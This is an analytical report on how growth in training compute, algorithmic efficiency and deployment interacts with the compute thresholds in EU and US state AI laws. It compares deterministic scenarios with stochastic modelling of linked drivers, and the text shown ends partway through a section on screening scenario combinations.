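# Modelling linked growth in compute, efficiency and deployment when setting AI regulatory thresholds

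## What do compute thresholds regulate, and what moves models across them?

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, set in an artificial intelligence (AI) law, above which a model's developer takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous capabilities, publishing a safety framework or reporting serious incidents to a public authority. Most of these duties do not apply to developers whose models fall below the threshold. The European Union and California already apply such thresholds, and New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027.

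These laws target general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn from broad data and can then perform many different tasks. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, a vast set of numbers, to improve its predictions, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, not operations per second). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need roughly a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws. Real clusters would take longer because they run below their rated speed.

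### Why regulators count operations

Legislators use training compute as a proxy for the risk of large-scale harm, which nobody can measure before a model is in use. More training compute goes with lower loss, meaning less error in the model's predictions, and this relation is regular enough that researchers call it a scaling law. Lower loss tends to go with better capabilities, which tend to go with greater risk because malicious users can do more with the model and people rely on it more heavily.

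None of these correlations is perfect, and the errors add up along the chain. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and on others the ability has appeared suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on basic arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but this may not matter to a regulator, since an almost correct answer is often useless. Risk also depends on factors outside training, such as how many people want to misuse a model and how well institutions cope when they try. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, still call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

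Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds because better proxies for risk are harder to use. Evaluations of a model's capabilities track risk more closely than compute does, but they take more work and come later, and user numbers are not available until release. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and the cost of the run gives it good reason to do so. The firms that rent out chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Training cost also rises with compute. Assuming an optimistic price for chip time, Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, so a high threshold exempts most start-ups and university groups. They conclude that regulators should use the threshold as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and then use evaluations to decide which safety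 measures a developer must take.

Heim and Koessler argue that developers cannot easily evade a compute threshold, because training with less compute produces a weaker model "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". But developers keep finding architectures and algorithms that achieve the same performance with fewer operations, and Hooker warned in 2024 that thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that such gains are ordinary progress, not evasion, and that they expect the relation between compute and risk to shift gradually. The distinction is fair, but a gradual shift can still leave a regulator's threshold in the wrong place.

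### The lines in law

The EU sets the lower threshold, at 10^25 FLOP. Under the AI Act as amended to July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds that figure. A model with such capabilities is classed as one "with systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The rule has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*.

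The threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider may contest by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

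California set its threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (the statutory term for a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts training one intending to use that much compute, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report at release and report critical safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, has heavier duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law has been in force since January 2026.

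New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same two tiers. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's definitions almost word for word but takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version also defined large developers by compute. The amendment replaced that test with the $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, Infobae reported in *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

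Illinois also adopted the 10^26 threshold and the same revenue tier, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Its law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many duties begin only in 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in Congress, would cover only developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

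President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first working compute threshold, a reporting requirement at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

### Three drivers and a product

Three quantities, called drivers from here on, determine whether a line like these catches the models its authors had in mind.

Training compute is the quantity the laws count. Developers increase it by spending more and by buying chips that do more operations per dollar.

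Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, so a threefold gain cuts the compute needed to a third. The gains come from better training algorithms, better architectures and better use of data, and no statute includes them in its compute count. Work done after the main training run can have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and related enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the compute count for models from 2024 and earlier. The EU and both coastal states include fine-tuning operations in their totals, but these totals don't measure how much each operation improves the model.

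Deployment scale is how much a model is used, measured in users, queries or the compute used to run it. Producing a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that the total across hundreds of millions of users can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. This report calls deployment scale "reach" when a regulator measures it by counting the people or businesses that use a model. European law already has a reach threshold for online platforms, set at 45 million monthly users in the Union. The American revenue tiers partly reflect a developer's commercial size, but they are a weak indicator of how many people use any one model.

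The first two drivers combine into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. With E for effective compute, C for training compute and A for the efficiency gain:

$$E = C \times A$$

Taking logarithms to base ten turns the product into a sum, and growth then adds up in orders of magnitude:

$$\log_{10} E = \log_{10} C + \log_{10} A$$

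Suppose a developer's largest run this year uses 10^25 FLOP, and this year is the reference date, so A is 1. Over the next twelve months, the developer's compute grows fourfold, close to the historical rate that Heim and Koessler report, and efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5, equivalent to doubling about every nine months. Next year's run then uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and its effective compute is 4 × 10^25 × 2.5 = 10^26, or 25.6 + 0.4 = 26.0 in base-10 logarithms. Effective compute has risen by one order of magnitude, but the training compute that the law counts has risen by only 0.6 of one.

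If the outcome of interest also grows in proportion to use, deployment scale becomes a third factor and its logarithm a third term. Proportionality is a simplifying assumption, because a single user can cause some harms, while others arise only with millions of users.

Effective compute is a better guide to what a model can do than the raw count, C. The statutes still use C because effective compute is much harder to establish. It depends on A, an estimate of the whole field's progress that a developer cannot read off its hardware logs.

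### What happens to a line that stays put

If the same rates continue for three years, a fixed compute threshold becomes wrong in two directions at once. The figures in this table are calculated by assuming steady growth and are not a forecast.

| Years elapsed | Developer's largest run (FLOP) | Effective compute of that run | Run needed to match a 10^26 model of year 0 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
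| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 10^28 | 6.4 × 10^24 |

The second column shows the threshold capturing more models over time. A developer that starts an order of magnitude below 10^26 crosses it after about 20 months, and others further back cross later, so a threshold meant for a few leading companies eventually covers many. Falling prices increase the number further. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips double every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost of their $70 million training run to $35 million in that time. Some of the newcomers will be small firms, and some of the models above the threshold may by then look harmless compared with the leading ones.

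The last column shows capable models falling below the thresholds. Performance that required 10^26 FLOP in year 0 requires 4 × 10^25 a year later and 6.4 × 10^24 by year 3, which is below even the EU's presumption threshold.

The two effects leave an eight-month gap for the developer in the table. Its model reaches the year-0 standard after twelve months and the legal threshold after twenty. In between, the model can do what legislators were worried about when they chose 10^26, but the law does not cover it. Faster efficiency growth makes the gap start earlier, while faster compute growth makes it both start and end earlier.

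It is not obvious whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, but cheaper compute is a reason to raise it, as is any evidence that models just above it are safe. Article 51(3) of the AI Act addresses at least part of this problem by requiring the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and it lists both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons. How far to move the threshold depends on future growth, so a regulator needs some kind of model of what drives that growth.

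### Two ways to model the drivers

The table is a deterministic scenario, in which an analyst picks one path for each driver and calculates a single outcome, usually without giving it a probability. Analysts often draw up several scenarios, such as a slow, a middle and a fast one. Each is easy to explain and check. But the analyst has to decide whether the fast scenario has fast growth in every driver or in only one, and that choice can greatly affect the results without being stated.

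A stochastic model replaces the single path with probability distributions. The analyst might assign probabilities to compute growth rates from threefold to fivefold a year, instead of fixing growth at fourfold. The model then produces a distribution of outcomes, which a regulator can use to estimate, for example, the chance that the gap in the table lasts longer than a year.

Monte Carlo simulation is the usual way to get that distribution. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If the gap exceeds a year in 3,000 of 10,000 runs, the estimated probability is 30%.

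The results then depend on how the computer draws the values. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that summarises how closely two quantities move together. Near 1, high values of one come with high values of the other, and near −1, high values of one come with low values of the other. Dependence is broader. Two drivers are dependent if knowing one changes what to expect of the other, which can be true even when their correlation is zero.

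A simulation that draws compute growth and efficiency growth separately treats them as independent. If the two growth rates are in fact positively correlated, the simulation will produce too few runs in which both are fast and too few in which both are slow. The average of log effective compute is the same either way, so an analyst cannot detect the error from the central estimate. The error affects the extremes, which matter most to a regulator worried about being surprised.

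Heim and Koessler expect more capable models to attract more users and heavier reliance, which would link deployment scale to compute and efficiency, the two drivers of capability. Yet no published study appears to have applied both a deterministic scenario and a stochastic model to the same threshold decision. To work out how treating linked drivers as separate affects a threshold, we therefore have to combine measurements of the drivers, forecasting models built for other purposes, and ordinary statistics.

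## How closely are compute, efficiency and deployment linked?

Two drivers can move together for three reasons. In a causal link, a change in one driver changes the other. For example, a developer with more chips can run more experiments to find better algorithms. In a common-cause link, something else moves both, as when one round of investment pays for chips and researchers. An estimation link comes from the way analysts measure the drivers. If they calculate one driver's growth by subtracting another's from a total, an error in the estimate they subtract causes an opposite error in the result.

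A causal link, a common cause and an estimation link can all produce the same correlation coefficient, but they differ in what happens to efficiency if a government limits training compute. With a causal link, efficiency growth slows as well. With a common cause, such as investment, efficiency growth slows only if the limit also reduces that investment. An estimation link gives no information about how efficiency would respond.

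### A correlation produced by subtraction

Suppose benchmark scores show that effective compute grew tenfold in a year. In base-10 logarithms, the growth rates of training compute and efficiency must then add up to one:

$$g_C + g_A = 1$$

If compute and efficiency together grew tenfold (1.0 on a log10 scale), an analyst who believes that training compute grew fourfold (0.6) must conclude that efficiency grew 2.5-fold (0.4). If better data raise the compute estimate to fivefold (0.7), the efficiency estimate drops to twofold (0.3), even though the algorithms have not changed. Across all the compute figures the analyst might try, the logarithms of the two growth factors have a correlation of −1.

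Published estimates work in much the same way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability, S, depends on its training compute, C, and the quality of its algorithms, b:

$$S = k \ln C + b$$

The constant k measures how much capability extra compute buys. Ho and colleagues estimated it from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which used one training recipe at several sizes. Any capability growth that compute cannot explain then counts as better algorithms. If frontier capability rises by g a year, rearranging the equation gives:

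$$\ln(\text{yearly efficiency gain}) = \frac{g}{k} - \ln(\text{yearly compute growth})$$

Ho and colleagues found a g of 0.55 and an average k of 0.168, and their central estimate of the efficiency gain is sixfold a year. Those values of g and k imply that effective compute grew about 26-fold a year, so a sixfold efficiency gain implies compute growth of roughly 4.5-fold. Had compute grown only threefold, the same capability data would have implied an efficiency gain of almost ninefold. The estimate is also very sensitive to k. A lower k means that extra compute improves capability less, so more of the measured progress is attributed to efficiency. The LLaMA 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and a 20-fold gain.

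Including this negative correlation in a model of past growth makes sense when the total is better known than its parts, but the correlation is not evidence that efficiency speeds up when compute slows down.

### Gains that grow with compute

The best evidence for a causal link from compute to efficiency comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without particular inventions to find out which ones were responsible for that fall.

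Gundlach and colleagues measure efficiency improvements by compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C/f, the gain is f. Earlier studies usually treated f as fixed, but Gundlach and colleagues allowed it to change with C.

The first step was a set of ablation experiments, which remove or swap one component of a model and measure the effect. These used a small Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and tested components including its activation functions, normalisation and optimiser. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped: together they gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM (long short-term memory network, a design that preceded the Transformer), whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Adding published estimates for better datasets, better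 tokenizers (which split text into units) and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the model for each unit of text) brought the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, from about 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. For each design they fitted a power law, in which L is the model's loss and L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes:

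$$L - L_0 = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent α came out at 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the Transformer improves faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how the efficiency gain, A, depends on the Transformer's training compute:

$$A \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067 \,-\, 1} \approx C^{0.4}$$

A tenfold increase in compute more than doubles the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM, even without new inventions. In the experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. A Transformer without several post-2017 improvements had a scaling exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version, so those improvements seem to help about equally at every scale.

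Changing how developers divide compute between model size and training data also matters more at large scale. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed with the Chinchilla scaling law that model size and training data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues used the published formulas to calculate the benefit of that correction.

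They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the 2023 compute level. At that level, the move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6, which multiply to about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, their shares are measured in logarithms, and Transformers and the Chinchilla correction together make up 88% of the total. The 22,000 that they tried to explain is 6.5 times larger than this total.

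These figures depend heavily on extrapolation. The LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, as Epoch AI notes in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, so the estimate for 2023 extends the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of their paper, which Epoch AI quotes, had a total above 20,000 at around 10^23 FLOP. The scale-dependent share is more robust, since it stayed above half in these tests.

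That share may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP in one study and a 20-fold gain at 10^20 in another, and in both the gain grew with compute. Using the earlier version's figures, Forethought also calculated that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 along the historical compute trend, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7, and nearly all of the gain would have come from the Transformer.

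Gundlach and colleagues, however, ran no experiments on training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12, compared with 3.7 for better recipes. If data matter that much, the 88% is a share of a total that leaves out a major source of gains. Gains from data may also not grow with compute. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare, and Forethought cites a paper claiming that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Epoch AI adds that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependent algorithms.

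Scale dependence also makes it hard to define a single rate of efficiency growth, because the rate depends on the baseline model. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM. The same series shows no efficiency growth relative to an ordinary Transformer, because its advantage stays constant at twofold.

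### Compute for experiments

Compute can also raise efficiency through research, because developers need chips to test ideas before they risk a full training run. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe this with a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate. With A for efficiency and X for the compute spent on experiments:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} X^{\lambda}$$

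A higher λ means experiments yield more, and a higher β means new ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises. After some months, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times that of experiment compute.

Suppose, for example, that training and experiment compute both grow fourfold a year and that efficiency grows at Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold. Effective compute then grows 14-fold a year. If compute growth halves in logarithmic terms, to twofold, efficiency growth also halves, to about 1.9-fold, and effective compute grows 3.7-fold. An analyst who assumed that efficiency growth would stay the same would predict sevenfold growth.

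The model also contains a common cause, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiment compute stay in proportion to total research compute. An extended version adds human researchers, whose numbers may depend on the same budgets. They have tested only part of this. The length of tasks that models could complete grew with compute at a similar rate in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which suggests that better algorithms shift the curve relating compute to task length without changing its slope. That fits Gundlach and colleagues' results, since both families are Transformers. It does not show that experiment compute produced the better algorithms.

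*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute their inventors used for the published experiments. Nine needed a negligible number of operations. Among the rest, the compute used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

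Barnett then asked which innovations could have been developed under a limit on compute. About half would have fitted under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half could have been developed on eight Nvidia H100 chips. He concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though he expects that the compute needed will keep rising. His figures exclude failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and closed laboratories' unpublished work. He also counts every innovation equally, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to very few.

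The Transformer shows how the two findings fit together. By Barnett's estimate, its inventors used only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of its benefit appeared only when developers trained far larger models. Forethought suggests that large scale also helps with discovery, because an algorithm whose advantage grows with compute is easy to notice at that scale, even when implemented poorly.

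Developers are also likely to substitute better algorithms for some compute when compute is scarce. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, expect limits on compute to slow progress somewhat, but expect developers to compensate partly by investing more in algorithms. Barnett also thinks scarcity would push researchers towards methods that need less compute. If so, efficiency growth may fall less when compute growth slows than the historical correlation between them implies.

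### Why estimates of efficiency growth disagree

Current estimates of yearly efficiency growth range from less than twofold to about 20-fold. Epoch AI collected two of the estimates in the table from other work: the threefold estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* and a much higher one by Aaron Scher (2025). The table also includes the personal best guess of Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay and led the *Rosetta Stone* study.

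| Source | Yearly gain | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | Public recipes and data, up to 10^19 FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× | Architecture and scaling, extrapolated to 2023 compute |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5–64× | Pretraining |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–40× | Mostly pretraining |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | Mostly pretraining |
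| Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's essay | 10× | 2–50× | All training, including post-training |
| Scher | 16×, or 20× as his overall judgement | 2–200× | Mostly pretraining |

The ranges are not comparable because some are statistical confidence intervals, some are personal judgements, and the one for Gundlach and colleagues comes from converting their exponent test into yearly rates.

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, has recently brought large gains, but developers publish too little about its compute to estimate a trend. Scale also matters, and Patel and Han say their models were too small to capture many of the gains available to frontier developers. The choice of capability level can change the estimate too. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in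 computer vision*, found that an earlier estimate for image recognition could vary about tenfold depending on whether the target was easy or hard to reach. Progress looks slower against an easy target because more compute soon brings even early models up to it.

Compute and efficiency may be correlated across developers, which is a more awkward problem. *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumed that everyone's algorithms improve at the same steady rate, so efficiency depends only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and that each chooses its compute after seeing how good its algorithms are.

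The direction of the error depends on the sign of the correlation. If laboratories with better algorithms also train on more data, the statistical model attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data and underestimates efficiency growth. If better algorithms let a laboratory use less data, the model overestimates it. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible, because the best-run firms may excel at everything, but a firm that already leads has less reason to spend more on scale.

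He simulated the error using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study. When true efficiency growth was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 between algorithm quality and the logarithm of dataset size, and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. He warns that the size of the error depends on his assumption about how much laboratories differ.

Limited evidence suggests that the true correlation is negative. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give an exponent of about 0.37 for the benefit of extra data, while the observational study found about 0.04. Whitfill calculates that the study may therefore have overstated the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold, in which case a yearly gain of 3× would shrink to roughly 1.13×. He calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and the high estimates from other methods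 make such slow progress hard to believe. Still, a published efficiency rate already depends on an assumption about how efficiency correlates with compute, so an analyst cannot just add a correlation to that rate.

### Training and serving on the same chips

Over several years, training compute and deployment scale should grow together. Customers' payments help finance new chips, and investors supply capital because they expect more customers. More compute also produces better models, which attract more use. Over a few months, however, the relationship can turn negative, because a developer's stock of chips is nearly fixed and chips used to answer queries are not available for training.

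Compute for serving customers and compute for training and experiments can grow together even while they compete for the same capacity. Suppose a developer triples its computing capacity in a year and raises the share it uses for serving customers from 40% to 60%. Serving compute grows 4.5-fold, and compute for training and experiments doubles. The yearly totals show a positive relation, but training and experiment compute would have tripled if the split had stayed the same.

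Outsiders struggle to measure this trade-off. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute by combining tax filings with Epoch AI's data and guessing which chips the company used, how fully it used them and what they cost. Their series covers training and experiments but not serving, so it cannot show how research and serving compute affect each other.

Individual releases can also depart from the trend. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly, but used about a fifth of the training compute. Improvement at that rate for a year would make training more than 200 million times as efficient, a figure Ho dismisses as a statistical artefact. Developers decide how much to train each model, and they may train one less if they are short of chips to serve it.

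Expected use also affects how developers train models. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. The Chinchilla scaling law gives the mix with the lowest loss, but it doesn't include the compute needed to run the finished model, which rises with the model's size. A developer that expects heavy use therefore has reason to choose a smaller model and more text than in that mix. Patel and Han say that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" in this sense, to save compute both in deployment and in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model must generate many answers.

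The Chinchilla formula, with the constants that Gundlach and colleagues list, gives an estimate of the extra training compute a smaller model needs. Starting from the recommended mix of model size and training text, a developer who halves the model's size needs 2.4 times as much text and 21% more training compute to reach the same loss. Cutting the model to a quarter of its size takes 2.9 times the original compute. Heavy expected use can therefore raise the number of operations counted towards a compute threshold without making the model more capable. It also makes the developer's algorithms look less efficient than they are.

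### Cheaper models and automated research

A gain in algorithmic efficiency does not always make a model cheaper to use. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, usually lowers the cost. Epoch AI's essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but the switch also substantially raised running costs. Some improvements cut serving costs without affecting training efficiency, including a memory-saving technique in Llama 3 that did not register as a compute gain under Patel and Han's method.

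If efficiency lowers the price of an answer, more people will probably use the model, but total serving compute could rise or fall. If the compute per answer halves and users ask for 50% more answers, serving compute falls by a quarter. If they ask for three times as many, it rises by half. A regulator that counted users could therefore record an increase in the same year that one measuring serving compute recorded a decrease.

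Deployment may also raise efficiency, because developers can use their models to do AI research. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of this work once models could handle tasks that take people tens of hours. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He argues that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, without developers training new models. Efficiency growth would then depend partly on how many copies a developer runs internally, which can't be measured by counting outside users.

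Whether this feedback would keep accelerating depends on the returns to research. Economists and AI forecasters often express these as a number, r, where doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, automated researchers improve themselves faster than new ideas become harder to find, and progress speeds up even without more compute, but if r is below 1, the feedback fades.

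Epoch AI's essay reports that existing estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, and Ho thinks they contain two errors. They assume efficiency grows about threefold a year, which is too low if his guess of tenfold is right, so r should be higher. But they also attribute to research effort gains that may have come from growing training compute, so r should be lower. He leans towards thinking compute would hold the process back, but doesn't rule out an acceleration.

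Training data could be another limit, though Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow the feedback but not stop it. Patel and Han relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by testing one dataset against another. If so, the part of efficiency growth that depends least on larger training runs might also be the easiest to automate.

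The table sets out the likely sign of each link, with a judgement of how good the evidence is.

| Pair of drivers | Likely sign | Time scale | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and efficiency, in reality | Positive, perhaps weaker when compute is scarce | Immediate where gains grow with scale; months to years through experiments | Moderate for direction; weak for size, which rests on small models |
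| Compute and efficiency, as estimates | Negative when analysts infer one from the other; uncertain sign for bias across laboratories | None, since it arises in the calculation | Strong for the subtraction effect; weak for the size of the bias |
| Compute and deployment, with a fixed stock of chips | Negative | Months | Strong logic, but little public measurement |
| Compute and deployment, as capacity grows | Positive | Years | Plausible economics; size unknown |
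| Efficiency and deployment, through lower prices | Positive for users; uncertain for serving compute | Months to a few years | Weak, and different for each kind of efficiency gain |
| Deployment and efficiency, through automated research | Positive | Months to years, depending on how much research models can do | Contested; estimates of the returns lie on both sides of the critical value |

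## How do scenarios treat drivers that move together?

Most of the links between compute, efficiency and deployment have a likely sign, but their size is poorly known. Scenarios seem to suit such links because an analyst can build scenarios without estimating any correlation, although choosing which values to combine in each one still implies a correlation.

### From single values to paths

An analyst chooses the drivers and the outcome to calculate, then picks a low, a central and a high value for each driver. The yearly growth factors below are illustrative. The central values for compute and efficiency match those in the earlier worked example of a developer whose largest run starts at 10^25 FLOP.

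| Driver | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3× | 4× | 5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4× |
| Deployment scale | 1.5× | 2× | 3× |

The analyst then combines these values into paths, usually a slow path with every low value, a central path, and a fast path with every high value. Each path gives one outcome. If harm grew in proportion to both effective compute and use, the outcome to measure would be the product of all three drivers. Over three years, that product grows by 2.5 orders of magnitude on the slow path, 3.9 on the central path and 5.3 on the fast path.

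Three drivers with three values each allow 27 combinations, and this procedure uses three of them. In those three, whenever compute growth is high, efficiency and deployment growth are high too. The rank correlation between each pair of drivers, which compares the order of the values and ignores their spacing, is exactly 1. So the analyst has assumed the strongest possible positive link, perhaps without thinking about correlation at all. The probability of the fast path depends on the true correlation, which a later section discusses.

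One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis ignores the links between drivers. The analyst moves each driver from low to high while holding the others at their central values, which takes seven runs for three drivers. In this example, the method shows that efficiency matters most, since moving it alone takes the outcome from 3.2 to 4.5 orders of magnitude. That range is less than half as wide as the one between the slow and fast paths, because no run moves two drivers away from their central values together.

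The method also gives the wrong effect for a single driver if that driver influences another. Lowering compute growth from fourfold to threefold, with efficiency growth fixed, reduces the three-year outcome by 0.37 orders of magnitude. If compute for experiments slows too, the research model of Whitfill and colleagues implies that efficiency growth eventually falls to about 2.1-fold. The total reduction is then 0.62 orders of magnitude.

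It is tempting to treat the bundled paths as the cautious choice, since they give the widest range for a product. They do not give the widest range for every outcome a regulator might care about. Take the gap from the earlier example, when a developer's model has reached the year-0 standard but not yet the legal line at 10^26 FLOP. For a developer that starts one order of magnitude below the line, with g for yearly growth in base-10 logarithms, the gap in years is:

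$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{g_C} - \frac{1}{g_C + g_A}$$

| Compute growth | Efficiency growth | Reaches year-0 standard (months) | Crosses legal line (months) | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 18.4 | 25.2 | 6.8 |
| Central | Central | 12.0 | 19.9 | 7.9 |
| High | High | 9.2 | 17.2 | 7.9 |
| High | Low | 13.7 | 17.2 | 3.5 |
| Low | High | 11.1 | 25.2 | 14.0 |

The gap grows from seven months to fourteen if compute growth is low and efficiency growth is high. That is the worst case for a law that counts operations, but a set of slow, central and fast scenarios leaves it out. A regulator who saw only those bundled paths would conclude that the gap lasts seven or eight months whatever happens.

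### Which combinations can occur?

An analyst who wants more than three paths but cannot present all 27 can screen the combinations for consistency. The analyst checks whether each value of one driver could occur with each value of the others, and keeps only the combinations in which every pair is possible. Suppose experts judge that low compute growth cannot occur with high efficiency growth, because researchers would lack chips for experiments, or with high deployment growth, because developers would lack chips to serve customers. Each judgement rules out three combinations, but one of these is the same for both, so five are removed and 22 remain.

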